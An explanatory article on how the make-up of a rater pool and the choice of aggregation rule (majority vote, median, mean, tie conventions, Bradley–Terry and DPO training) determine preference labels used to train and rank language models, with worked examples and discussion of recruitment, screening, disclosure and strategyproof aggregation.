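# How the Make-up of a Rater Pool Determines Aggregated Preference Labels

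## Raters, preference labels and the rules that combine them

A preference label records a judgment about an AI model's output, such as that one answer is better than another or that an answer is acceptable. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these labels to train their models and to rank finished ones. The judgments come from raters, who can be people or AI models (much of the research literature calls them annotators or labelers). When several raters disagree about the same answer, the developer needs a rule for combining their judgments into one result. The result depends on that rule and on who the raters were, as well as on what they thought.

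The best-known use of preference labels in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preference data and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods in the final stages of training, including one that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Raters matter most where a computer can't check the answers, as with style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

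Companies usually repeat these steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies, and some judgments now come from AI models, which are cheap to run at scale but may pass on their own biases. People still take part in the process. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in a September 2026 system card that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks.

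### From a prompt to a label

Raters see a prompt that a user typed or might type, along with two or more candidate answers. Depending on the interface, they may rate each answer separately from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), or give it a thumbs up or down. Lambert reports that they more often compare answers on a scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, sometimes with a tie in the middle. Several projects collected these grades but trained only on which answer the rater preferred, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

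*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA built a public dataset of preference labels. The team took prompts from real chatbot conversations and had two different language models answer each one. Three to five raters then compared the answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The team discarded any pair for which at least one rater found neither answer valid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if those ratings were more than two points apart. Otherwise, it rounded their average to a whole number, which became the preference label. A label of 0 means a tie, and the team left ties out when it trained its reward models.

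Suppose five raters give −2, −1, −1, +2 and +3. The average of all five is +0.2, which rounds to a tie. A rule that averages only the three ratings closest to each other uses −2, −1 and −1, and drops the ratings from the two raters who clearly preferred the second answer. The average is then −1.33, which rounds to −1, meaning the first answer is slightly better.

Wang and colleagues dropped widely split pairs because they suspected that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. Similar filtering for an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), excluded roughly half of all the ratings from about 1,000 raters in the United States. Agreement on how helpful the answers were rose from 0.465 to 0.706, on a statistic for which 1 is perfect, but agreement is bound to look better after the ratings that disagreed most are removed.

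A dataset's rater pool is everyone whose judgments enter it. Wang and colleagues used a pool of more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. The three to five who judged a given pair are that pair's item panel. A pool's composition is each group's share of it, with groups defined by demographics or ideology or, for AI raters, by model and prompt. The target population is the people whose judgment the label should express, and it need not resemble the pool. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, in which the researcher defines the target population and recruits with it in mind.

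### Combining judgments item by item and across a dataset

An aggregation rule turns several judgments into one label or score. For a single item, a majority vote keeps the verdict that most raters gave, the median is the middle rating in order of size, and the mean is the average. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the majority vote as standard when developers prepare labels for reward models.

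A vote needs a rule for ties, and the choice of rule can have a large effect on the result. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two experts disagreed on half of the pairs. Depending on how Jha treated such splits, the experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of the pairs examined.

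Judgments also meet when a developer trains one model on the whole dataset. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that answer X beats answer Y depends only on the difference between their scores, r(X) and r(Y):

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(Y) − r(X)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for who the rater was. When some raters prefer X and others prefer Y, training fits a single pair of scores to all their comparisons, so the gap between the scores depends on how many comparisons each group supplied.

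*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. The language model itself scores each answer. The score is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model gives the answer and the probability a fixed reference copy gives it. Training on a comparison raises the winning answer's probability relative to the losing one's, with the strongest effect on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO still uses the same raters' comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry formula. Both DPO and training with a separate reward model are pooled training whenever the developer feeds in all raters' comparisons without distinguishing between raters.

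A developer can train a reward model on the majority label for each item or on every individual judgment. Zhang and colleagues tried both. On MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, their Bradley–Terry model gave the favored answer an average probability of 79% after training on majority labels and 67% after training on all judgments. Training on all judgments thus produced less confident predictions, but with either method the reward models favored one answer about as strongly on pairs that had split the raters as on pairs that had not.

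Reversals on individual items can cancel out when the labels are totalled. Jha also analysed the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite answers on 9.2% of these pairs, but the six models that wrote the answers ranked in the same order with either set of labels. A ranking of only six models is less likely to change than a longer one, and Jha estimates an 86% probability that the same shifts would reorder a ranking of ten. Jha also expects reward models to reproduce the reversals, because they learn from individual pairs, but did not train one to test this.

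### One answer, two groups, two pools

A hypothetical example shows how the pool's composition affects the result. Raters from two groups, such as doctors and patients or voters of two parties, score one answer from 1 to 5. In Group A, 60% of raters give it a 5, 20% give it a 4 and 20% give it a 2. In Group B, 30% give it a 4, 50% give it a 2 and 20% give it a 1. A score of 4 or 5 counts as approval.

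Now let a developer mix the groups in two different ways and have the entire pool judge the answer.

| | Group A | Group B | Pool with 36% from A | Pool with 50% from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 5 | 60% | 0% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Rating of 4 | 20% | 30% | 26.4% | 25% |
| Rating of 2 | 20% | 50% | 39.2% | 35% |
| Rating of 1 | 0% | 20% | 12.8% | 10% |
| Mean | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.05 | 3.3 |
| Approval | 80% | 30% | 48% | 55% |
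| Median | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the developer adopts one of three rules: the answer passes if the mean rating reaches 3, if the median rating reaches 3, or if more than half of the raters approve. When 36% of the pool comes from Group A, the answer passes under the mean rule but fails under the other two. When that share is 50%, it passes under all three, even though no rater has changed their mind.

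The rules disagree in the first pool because they treat strong ratings differently. A 5 is two points above the cutoff and a 2 is one point below it, so a rater who gives a 5 offsets two raters who give a 2 in the mean, but only one in a vote. Each rule therefore has its own threshold share, the share of Group A at which its verdict changes. The developer can't tell from the ratings which pool they should have recruited, because that depends on the target population.

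### Noise and different standards

The example doesn't show why the raters disagree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual assumption that for any two answers there is one fixed probability that a rater will prefer the first, and that each label is a noisy draw from it. Disagreement is then like the scatter in repeated measurements, and it averages out with enough labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept this assumption provided that raters understand the question the same way, their views are stable from day to day, and the interface doesn't bias them in one direction. Many comparisons probably meet these conditions, especially those in which one answer is clearly better.

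Raters may also disagree because they want different things. Xu and colleagues separate this legitimate variation from errors such as a misread instruction or a stray click. Zhang and colleagues found that raters diverged, by their definition, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in an unfiltered version of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and noted likely causes, often more than one per pair. They judged that the length of the answers played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and a preference for short answers is hard to dismiss as noise. An ambiguous prompt played a part in 20% and 22%, and errors in an answer, which one rater may catch and another miss, in 14% and 24%. These percentages are rough, since the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

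A single panel's votes seldom show why its raters disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that in hate-speech data with three raters per post, a 2–1 split may mean that people draw the line in different places or that one of them misread the post. Collecting more pairwise comparisons does not necessarily help either. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) proves that many measures of disagreement require information about three options at a time. Suppose half of a pool ranks three answers in the order X, Y, Z and the other half in the order Z, Y, X. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, as it would if everyone ranked at random. The two groups can be detected only by looking at all three answers together, because Y is always ranked second.

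Letting raters approve more than one answer can show when they find several acceptable, which forced choices hide. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers to 107 prompts on locally contested subjects, with three participants judging each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had majority approval, so a label that names one winner discards an answer that most of the panel accepted. Chua and colleagues connect this pattern with coexisting cultural and historical outlooks, and some of the participants' written reasons support that link. The 79% figure alone does not, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts.

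Some raters have no settled preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a long line of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. They add that two raters can each be perfectly consistent but interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's classification of harm flipped on 18.6% of prompts. But removing these raters also changes the composition of the pool, unless inconsistency is equally common in every group.

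Averaging removes only errors that have no common direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that stressful working conditions could tilt many raters' judgments the same way, and extra labels collected under the same conditions would not remove that tilt. Extra labels do not remove a difference between groups either. A panel of three from the pool that is 36% Group A might by chance consist entirely of Group A, and would then probably approve the answer. A panel of ten thousand from that pool will almost certainly show about 48% approval and reject it, while ten thousand raters from the evenly mixed pool will show about 55% and accept it.

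## How a rater pool gets its composition

The share of raters from each group usually results from the developer's choice of recruitment platform, working language, pay rate and entrance test. Developers make these choices mostly with cost and quality in mind, and seldom set target shares for particular groups. The shares then change as some raters fail later checks and others quit.

### Recruitment

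OpenAI's early projects show how much a rater pool's make-up depends on where the developer recruits. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the company hired and trained its own labelers, and the 21 who answered a voluntary survey tended to be White and American. Two years later, it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that 22% of those who answered a similar survey were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. Only 19 people responded, less than half the team, so each person accounts for about five percentage points.

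Anthropic's raters of the same year, by contrast, were all in the United States, and 68% were White, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025). The company found most of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and picked the most prolific workers.

Both pools were fairly young and highly educated, which fits what developers ask for. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that labelers are supposed to have a good education and excellent English. The English requirement makes sense because people who struggle with the language would probably judge long English answers badly, but it excludes most of the world. Pay also affects who joins, since an hourly rate that attracts a graduate in Dhaka may not attract one in Chicago.

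Developers can't always correct the resulting mix directly. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't hire contractors on demographic criteria "for legal reasons". Instead, it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and took their answers into account.

### Screening

Some entrance tests check only whether a person pays attention and can do the task. For *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), online workers who wrote example answers had to count the Rs in "strawberry", work out a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes and suggest a dish made with eggs and tomatoes.

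Tests for preference work often compare applicants' judgments with someone else's. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes developers who keep only the labelers who agree closely with experts. At OpenAI, the researchers flagged sensitive texts and ranked model outputs themselves, then gave applicants similar tasks. They looked for about 75% agreement on each task, and for a score of 6 out of 7 on applicants' answers to delicate prompts. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective. Still, an applicant who understood the task but ranked more than a quarter of the answers differently from the researchers was at a disadvantage. Such a test makes sense if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment to new cases, as Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, but less so if they are meant to represent the public.

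OpenAI also checked whether its results depended on the people it had selected. It hired more labelers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and they had similar preferences among the models. The new labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team, so screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually like-minded group. OpenAI also split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

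These results are reassuring, but they cover only the kind of people Upwork and Scale AI supplied. The models compared also differed widely in quality. OpenAI's labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the older model it was built on, 85% of the time, and most pools will choose the better answer when the gap is that large.

### How a quality filter becomes a group filter

A test that has nothing to do with opinions still changes a pool's composition if groups pass it at different rates. If a share *a* of the applicants belongs to Group A, and the two groups pass at rates *p*(A) and *p*(B), then Group A's share of the people who pass is

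*a* · *p*(A) / [*a* · *p*(A) + (1 − *a*) · *p*(B)]

Suppose equal numbers of people from the two groups in the earlier example apply, and 45% of Group A and 80% of Group B pass. Group A then makes up 36% of the remaining raters. Approval of the answer falls from 55% to 48%, reversing the majority's verdict, even if those who pass hold the same views as those in their group who fail.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. A hard test that 9% of Group A and 16% of Group B pass has the same effect. Small gaps also compound. Three steps in a row that each keep 66% of Group A and 80% of Group B would reduce Group A's share from 50% to 36% as well. A reading test in a second language, a time limit and a rule about missed sessions could each create such a gap, and a developer who looked at only one of them might not think it worth fixing.

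Screening raters for agreement with the researchers can change the pool's ratings even when both groups pass at the same rate. The proportion of each group stays the same, but within each group the screening favors people whose tastes resemble the researchers'.

### Filtering for consistency

Something like this happened when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters. They used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores on that theme by the variance expected from an equal number of that rater's scores picked at random. A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. They then split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly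 drew five raters per prompt, and recorded whether the majority put the harm above or below 50.

The 18.6% of labels mentioned earlier comes from the paper's abstract, but the appendix gives smaller counts. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only the more consistent raters changed 17 labels, or 11.3% of the 150 prompts, and panels of only the less consistent raters produced another 11 changes. The 18.6% is close to the sum of these two counts, which would mix the effect of keeping only the more consistent raters with the effect of keeping only the less consistent ones. Dropping a random half of the raters would probably change some labels too, so the effect of consistency alone may be smaller than 11.3%.

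The filter probably changed the demographic mix very little. Race, gender, age, education, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency among 97 of the raters. This evidence is indirect, and the sample is too small to rule out small effects. A table of group shares before and after filtering would be more convincing.

The filter also made the pool stricter, because the more consistent raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average. It isn't clear that the raters it removed were unreliable. Li and colleagues built their prompts to span many levels of harm, and a careful rater who gives a mild question about self-harm a 20 and a dangerous one a 90 will have a higher ratio than a rater who gives every question about self-harm a 95.

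Showing a rater the same item twice is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset with rater profiles, in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart out of 100. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain as a difference in values. The researchers recommend that repeats make up 5–8% of each rater's items. Before removing anyone, a developer who also knows which group each rater belongs to can then check whether one group fails this test more often.

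### Dropout and assignment

Raters also select themselves. People quit if they find the work dull, upsetting or badly paid, and the remaining raters often supply more of the labels. If those who quit over violent content would have judged it most harshly, the pool becomes more lenient even though no one was removed by a screening test.

Each item then goes to a few raters chosen at random. In a pool split evenly between Groups A and B, a quarter of three-person panels will consist of a single group. A panel from Group A would approve the answer in the earlier example by majority about 90% of the time, and a panel from Group B about 22%. Over a whole dataset, though, random assignment favors neither group.

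### Why the effect stays hidden

Someone who downloads the finished dataset can rarely trace any of these steps. Xu and colleagues point out that the major public preference datasets contain, for each item, either one rater's judgment or a consensus label. NVIDIA first released HelpSteer2 with only average scores and added the individual ratings later.

Individual ratings show that raters disagreed. A researcher also needs rater identifiers to find out whether the same people keep dissenting, and background information to find out whether the dissenters belong to the same group. OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's labelers was anonymous, so its figures can't show whether Filipino and American labelers preferred different answers.

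Companies also disclose less than they used to. Chalkidis examined what five of them had published about six model families up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Model family | Early disclosure about raters | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Number, sources, screening and demographics (2022) | None |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Sources, selection and demographics (2022) | Outside platforms engage and manage the workers |
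| Llama (Meta) | Skills tests, possibly only for people who wrote example answers; no number or demographics (2023) | None |
| Gemini (Google) | A statement that "certain" projects consider diversity of gender, age and ethnicity | None |
| Gemma (Google) and Qwen (Alibaba) | None | None |

Anthropic still described its arrangements in similar terms in September 2026. NVIDIA is more open about HelpSteer3 and has published how many raters there were and how many countries they came from.

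Chalkidis doesn't rule out commercial secrecy but gives more weight to three other explanations: newer documents focus on reasoning and other new abilities, the methods for collecting human feedback may have changed little, and AI models now supply much of the data. Chalkidis objects that, whatever the reason, the silence hides the workers, many of whom live in poorer countries according to press reports.

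Academic papers have slowly begun to report more about their raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved steadily until about 2022 and more slowly after that. The papers described how raters were recruited for 90% of the tasks, but gave the raters' language proficiency for only 24% and their training for 19%. For 72 further tasks that the team coded by hand, no paper reported the raters' political orientation. Studies that used raters to evaluate models gave less detail than studies that built datasets.

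There are good reasons to withhold some of this information. Kunilovskaya and colleagues themselves warn that researchers shouldn't collect sensitive data to meet demands for demographic detail when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe. In a small pool, a few facts can identify a person. The InstructGPT survey seems to have had a single Zimbabwean respondent, and a more detailed table could have revealed that person's age and education to colleagues. Religion, politics and sexual orientation carry greater risks, especially in countries where raters could lose their jobs or their freedom over an answer. A developer can limit these risks by publishing results for broad groups instead of individual profiles, but outsiders then have to accept the developer's choice of groups.

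## Majority vote and the median

A developer who knows how often each group in a pool approves an answer can work out which pools would accept it by majority vote. Suppose a share *p* of the pool belongs to Group A, and Groups A and B approve the answer at rates *a* and *b*. The approval rate of the whole pool is then

*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*

The majority label changes when this rate passes one half, which happens at

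threshold share = (0.5 − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In the running example, 80% of Group A and 30% of Group B approve, so the threshold share is 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. The pool with 36% from Group A rejects the answer because it is below this threshold, and the evenly mixed pool accepts it because it is above.

Group A can win the vote with less than half of the pool because 80% of its members approve, while 70% of Group B disapprove. The threshold share is below one half whenever *a* and *b* add up to more than 1, so majority vote doesn't always favor the larger group. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, concludes that majority voting typically produces a Western, White and male perspective. That may be true of many datasets, but it depends on who is in the pool. Filipinos and Bangladeshis far outnumbered Americans among the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's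 survey, and a vote among them could favor a different perspective.

Some answers have no threshold share. If both groups approve at rates above one half, every mixture of them accepts the answer, and if both rates are below one half, every mixture rejects it. No mixture changes the label when the groups approve at 95% and 55%, even though they disagree a good deal. With rates of 52% and 48%, the label changes as one group's share passes one half, although the groups hardly differ.

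The composition of a rater pool may make no difference to the majority label on most items. *The Consensus Trap* cites research on Jury Learning, a method that lets a developer choose the composition of a simulated jury. Changing the jury altered 14% of verdicts on whether content was toxic. That percentage would differ for other juries and other content.

In practice, a developer has to estimate the approval rates, and small errors in them can change the threshold share substantially. If the 30% for Group B came from 50 raters, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 43%. Even with Group A's rate fixed at 80%, the threshold share could then be anywhere from about 20% to 52%. A developer whose pool was 36% Group A couldn't tell whether that share was above or below the threshold.

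The developer also chooses the 0.5 in the formula. If an answer needs approval from two-thirds of raters, the threshold share rises to 73%, and the evenly mixed pool rejects the answer too. With three or more groups, Group A has no single threshold share, because the effect of adding its members depends on whom they replace.

### Larger panels

The approval rate of 48% describes the whole pool, but most items go to only a few raters, and the number who approve varies by chance. If a developer draws raters independently from a large pool, a majority of the panel approves the answer with these probabilities:

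| Raters on the panel | Pool with 36% from A | Pool with 50% from A | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 55% | 7 |
| 3 | 47% | 57% | 10 |
| 101 | 34% | 84% | 50 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 99.9% | 90 |

With three raters, chance hides most of the difference between the pools, but with 1,001 the choice of pool nearly determines the label. A larger panel reflects the pool's majority more reliably, so the label depends more on the pool's composition. A developer who has too few raters from Group A therefore can't solve the problem by hiring more people through the same channel.

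This may seem to contradict Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a well-known argument for large groups. The theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If voters judge independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that this happens because the share of correct votes converges on each voter's chance of being correct.

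As a panel drawn from a mixed pool grows, its share of approvals likewise converges on the pool's approval rate. Suppose the correct verdict on the answer in the running example is to approve. A rater chosen at random from the pool with 36% from Group A would be right only 48% of the time, so enlarging the panel would make the majority label less likely to be correct.

The theorem suits items with a correct answer, such as whether a response contains an arithmetic error. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) also assumes a true label and derives the conditions under which majority vote recovers it with the lowest theoretically possible error. A question of taste or values may have no true label, in which case a larger panel can only measure the pool's opinion more precisely.

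The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters also share influences that push them the same way, including a common language and common evidence. For raters, these include the developer's guidelines and the design of the interface. If the guidelines make everyone stricter, both groups approve less often, and a larger panel reflects that shift as accurately as it reflects the pool's composition.

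### From majority vote to the median

With an odd number of raters, the median (the middle rating) of accept-or-reject labels is the same as the majority vote. If 0 means reject and 1 means accept, the median is 1 exactly when more than half of the raters accept.

On a longer scale, the median reaches a given mark exactly when more than half of the raters give at least that mark. Each mark is therefore decided by a separate majority vote, with its own threshold for a group's share of the pool. In the running example, the median is 2 when Group A makes up less than 40% of the pool, 4 between 40% and 83%, and 5 above that. The median skips 3 because nobody gave that rating. If Group A's share rises from 39% to 41%, the median jumps from 2 to 4, while the mean rises only from 3.10 to 3.14.

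That jump may be surprising, since the median has a reputation for robustness. Statisticians measure robustness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of values whose replacement can push the result arbitrarily far. The median's breakdown point is one half, while the mean's is close to zero in a large sample because a single extreme value can move it any distance. Suppose five raters score an answer 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 out of 100, but the rater who meant 90 types 0 by mistake. The median falls from 80 to 75, and the mean from 80 to 62.

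The median limits the damage that a few careless or malicious raters can do. It offers less protection against a change in the pool's composition, because a new group can shift the median without giving extreme ratings. Its members may give the same ratings as everyone else, but in different proportions. When raters are split into two camps of nearly equal size, a small change in those sizes can move the median from one camp's ratings to the other's. If most raters give similar ratings, the same change hardly moves the median.

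A mixed pool's median always lies between the medians of its groups. If two groups have the same median, their shares don't affect the pool's median, however much their ratings differ otherwise. In the running example, the groups' medians are 5 and 2, so the pool's median can range from 2 to 5 depending on the groups' shares.

### Ties and even panels

A panel with an even number of raters has no middle rater. If four raters give 2, 2, 4 and 5, the two middle ratings are 2 and 4. The developer can use the lower one, the upper one or their midpoint of 3, which no rater gave. With a pass mark of 3, the answer fails under the first convention and passes under the other two. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use the lower middle rating. In an accept-or-reject vote, that means counting a tie as a rejection.

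In small panels, the rule for ties can matter more than the pool's composition. Four raters from the evenly mixed pool split 2–2 on the answer about 37% of the time. The answer passes 39% of the time if ties count as rejections and 76% if they count as acceptances. For the pool with 36% from Group A, the figures are 28% and 66%. Changing the tie rule moves the chance of acceptance by about 37 points, compared with only 10 or 11 for changing the pool. This helps explain why the treatment of ties mattered so much in Jha's analysis of MultiPref, which had two experts and two crowdworkers for each pair.

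Panels with an odd number of raters can also tie if there are more than two possible labels. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) describes a majority vote among eleven language models that classify texts, in which tied labels are ranked "lexicographically", that is, in dictionary order. If "accept" and "reject" tied, this rule would always choose "accept", whereas a coin toss would favor neither label.

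Losing a rater can also create a tie. At 48% approval, about three-quarters of three-person panels split 2–1, and removing a rater from the majority leaves a 1–1 tie. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, shows that randomly removing raters can flip labels decided by a single vote, and that these flips can change the ranking of the systems. A few flipped labels reorder only systems with close scores.

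### The median voter theorem

The case for the median is stronger when raters choose a point on a scale, such as how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, from 1 to 5. Preferences on such a scale are single-peaked if each rater has a favorite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. In 1948, the economist Duncan Black showed that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, the median of their favorite points wins a majority vote against any other point, a result known as the median voter theorem.

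The median wins a majority vote against any lower point because the rater whose favorite is the median prefers it, and so does everyone whose favorite is higher. Together they make up more than half of the panel. The same reasoning applies to any higher point, with the raters whose favorites are lower.

Preferences aren't always single-peaked. A rater may want a chatbot either to answer a medical question fully or to refuse outright, and consider a partial answer worse than both. With such preferences, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of the pool ranks three answers X, Y, Z, another third ranks them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of the pool prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X, so each answer loses to one of the others. Answers also differ in accuracy, length and tone, and the theorem doesn't generally hold with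 more than one dimension.

A quality rating also differs from a favorite point. Raters who give an answer a 5 consider it excellent, but we can't infer from that rating how cautious they would like a chatbot to be. The theorem applies to quality ratings only if raters want the recorded score to be as close as possible to their own.

Even when the theorem's conditions hold, the winning option is the median preference among the people who voted. If everyone in Group A wants caution level 4 and everyone in Group B wants level 2, the winner is the level preferred by whichever group makes up more than half of the pool.

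### Raters who misreport

When raters have single-peaked preferences, the median has the further advantage of being strategyproof, which means that no rater can ever get a better outcome by misreporting. Suppose three raters favor caution levels 2, 3 and 5, so the median is 3. The rater who favors 5 can't raise the median by reporting a higher number, and would lower it by reporting a number below 3. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace this result to the economist Hervé Moulin's 1980 work.

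Item-by-item majority votes can also be strategyproof. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove this for people whose benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of its features and who care about their total benefit across all questions. These people gain nothing by voting for the answer they like less, because their vote could only help it win. The proof holds for any set of voters, even one that doesn't resemble the target population. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that in ordinary RLHF, the weight of each person's preferences already depends implicitly on who enters the pool.

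Dishonesty is a greater danger when a developer trains a model on everyone's preferences at once, because raters can exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under one existing method, a single dishonest rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the raters as a whole. In the paper's example, the rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

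They propose a method that uses medians instead:

1. Fit a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons. The method assumes that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer.
2. For each rater, find the range of weights that is consistent with the comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and repeat this for every combination of weights within those ranges.
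4. Choose the model behavior that scores best under the least favorable of these medians.

This method is only approximately strategyproof. Whatever the other raters report, with high probability the most a rater can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons from each rater. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit, provided they covered the possible behaviors equally well. Some incentive to lie remains because the method estimates the weights, and an error can turn a small positive weight into a negative one.

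Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a fully strategyproof method, which removes any incentive to misreport preferences, provides in the worst case at most 1/*k* of the total benefit that the best possible model would provide to *k* raters. They avoid this loss by making their method only approximately strategyproof and by assuming that the model can vary each feature independently of the others.

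They also assume that the raters represent the population the model should serve, and their guarantee does not help if that assumption is wrong. If everyone in Group A wants longer answers and everyone in Group B wants shorter ones, the median weight on length changes sign when Group A's share of the raters passes one half, even if every rater is honest.

The median weight can also differ from the weight that would benefit the raters most in total. The proof that the method approaches the best model relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of raters grows. Suppose 60% of raters slightly dislike a feature and give it a weight of −0.1, while 40% care about it a lot and give it a weight of 1. The median is −0.1 and the average is 0.34, and recruiting more raters in the same proportions won't change either number.

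Hao and Duan (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about honesty. In their model, each rater reports a probability that one answer will prove better than another, and the system adopts the median. They argue that all raters will end up reporting the same number, which could be anything from 0 to 1 and need not match any rater's opinion.

The two conclusions differ because the raters want different things. In Moulin's setting, they want the result to be close to their favorite point, and in Kleine Buening and colleagues' setting, they want the trained model to behave as they prefer. In the 2024 model, they want the system to pick their own report, so a rater with an unusual opinion has a better chance by copying the others than by being honest. The paper describes this as an attempt to pull the result toward one's own preference, but copying the others doesn't move the result in that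 direction.

In their 2026 paper, the same authors accept that the median encourages honesty when preferences are single-peaked, but they criticize its accuracy. Even if everyone is honest, the median never gives full weight to the most accurate rater, so its average error need not approach that rater's error over time. This criticism applies when someone can check later who was right, as with a prediction of traffic congestion, but has little force for judgments of taste.

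The 2024 model does describe an incentive that some raters may face. If a developer pays or keeps raters according to how often they agree with the rest, the raters have a reason to guess the majority's answer. Hao and Duan demonstrate a similar problem with methods that estimate each rater's reliability from agreement between raters. When all the others give the same answer, these methods give more weight to a rater who always goes along with the others than to an honest one. Raters from a small group would then have the most to gain by hiding their opinions. The recorded votes could make the pool look more uniform than it is, even if the developer had recruited a good mix.

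### When a majority accepts several answers

A pool's composition can also change which of two answers wins when most raters in every pool would accept both. Chua and colleagues give the example of the year in which Malaysia became independent. Either 1957 or 1963 can be an acceptable answer, because the Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

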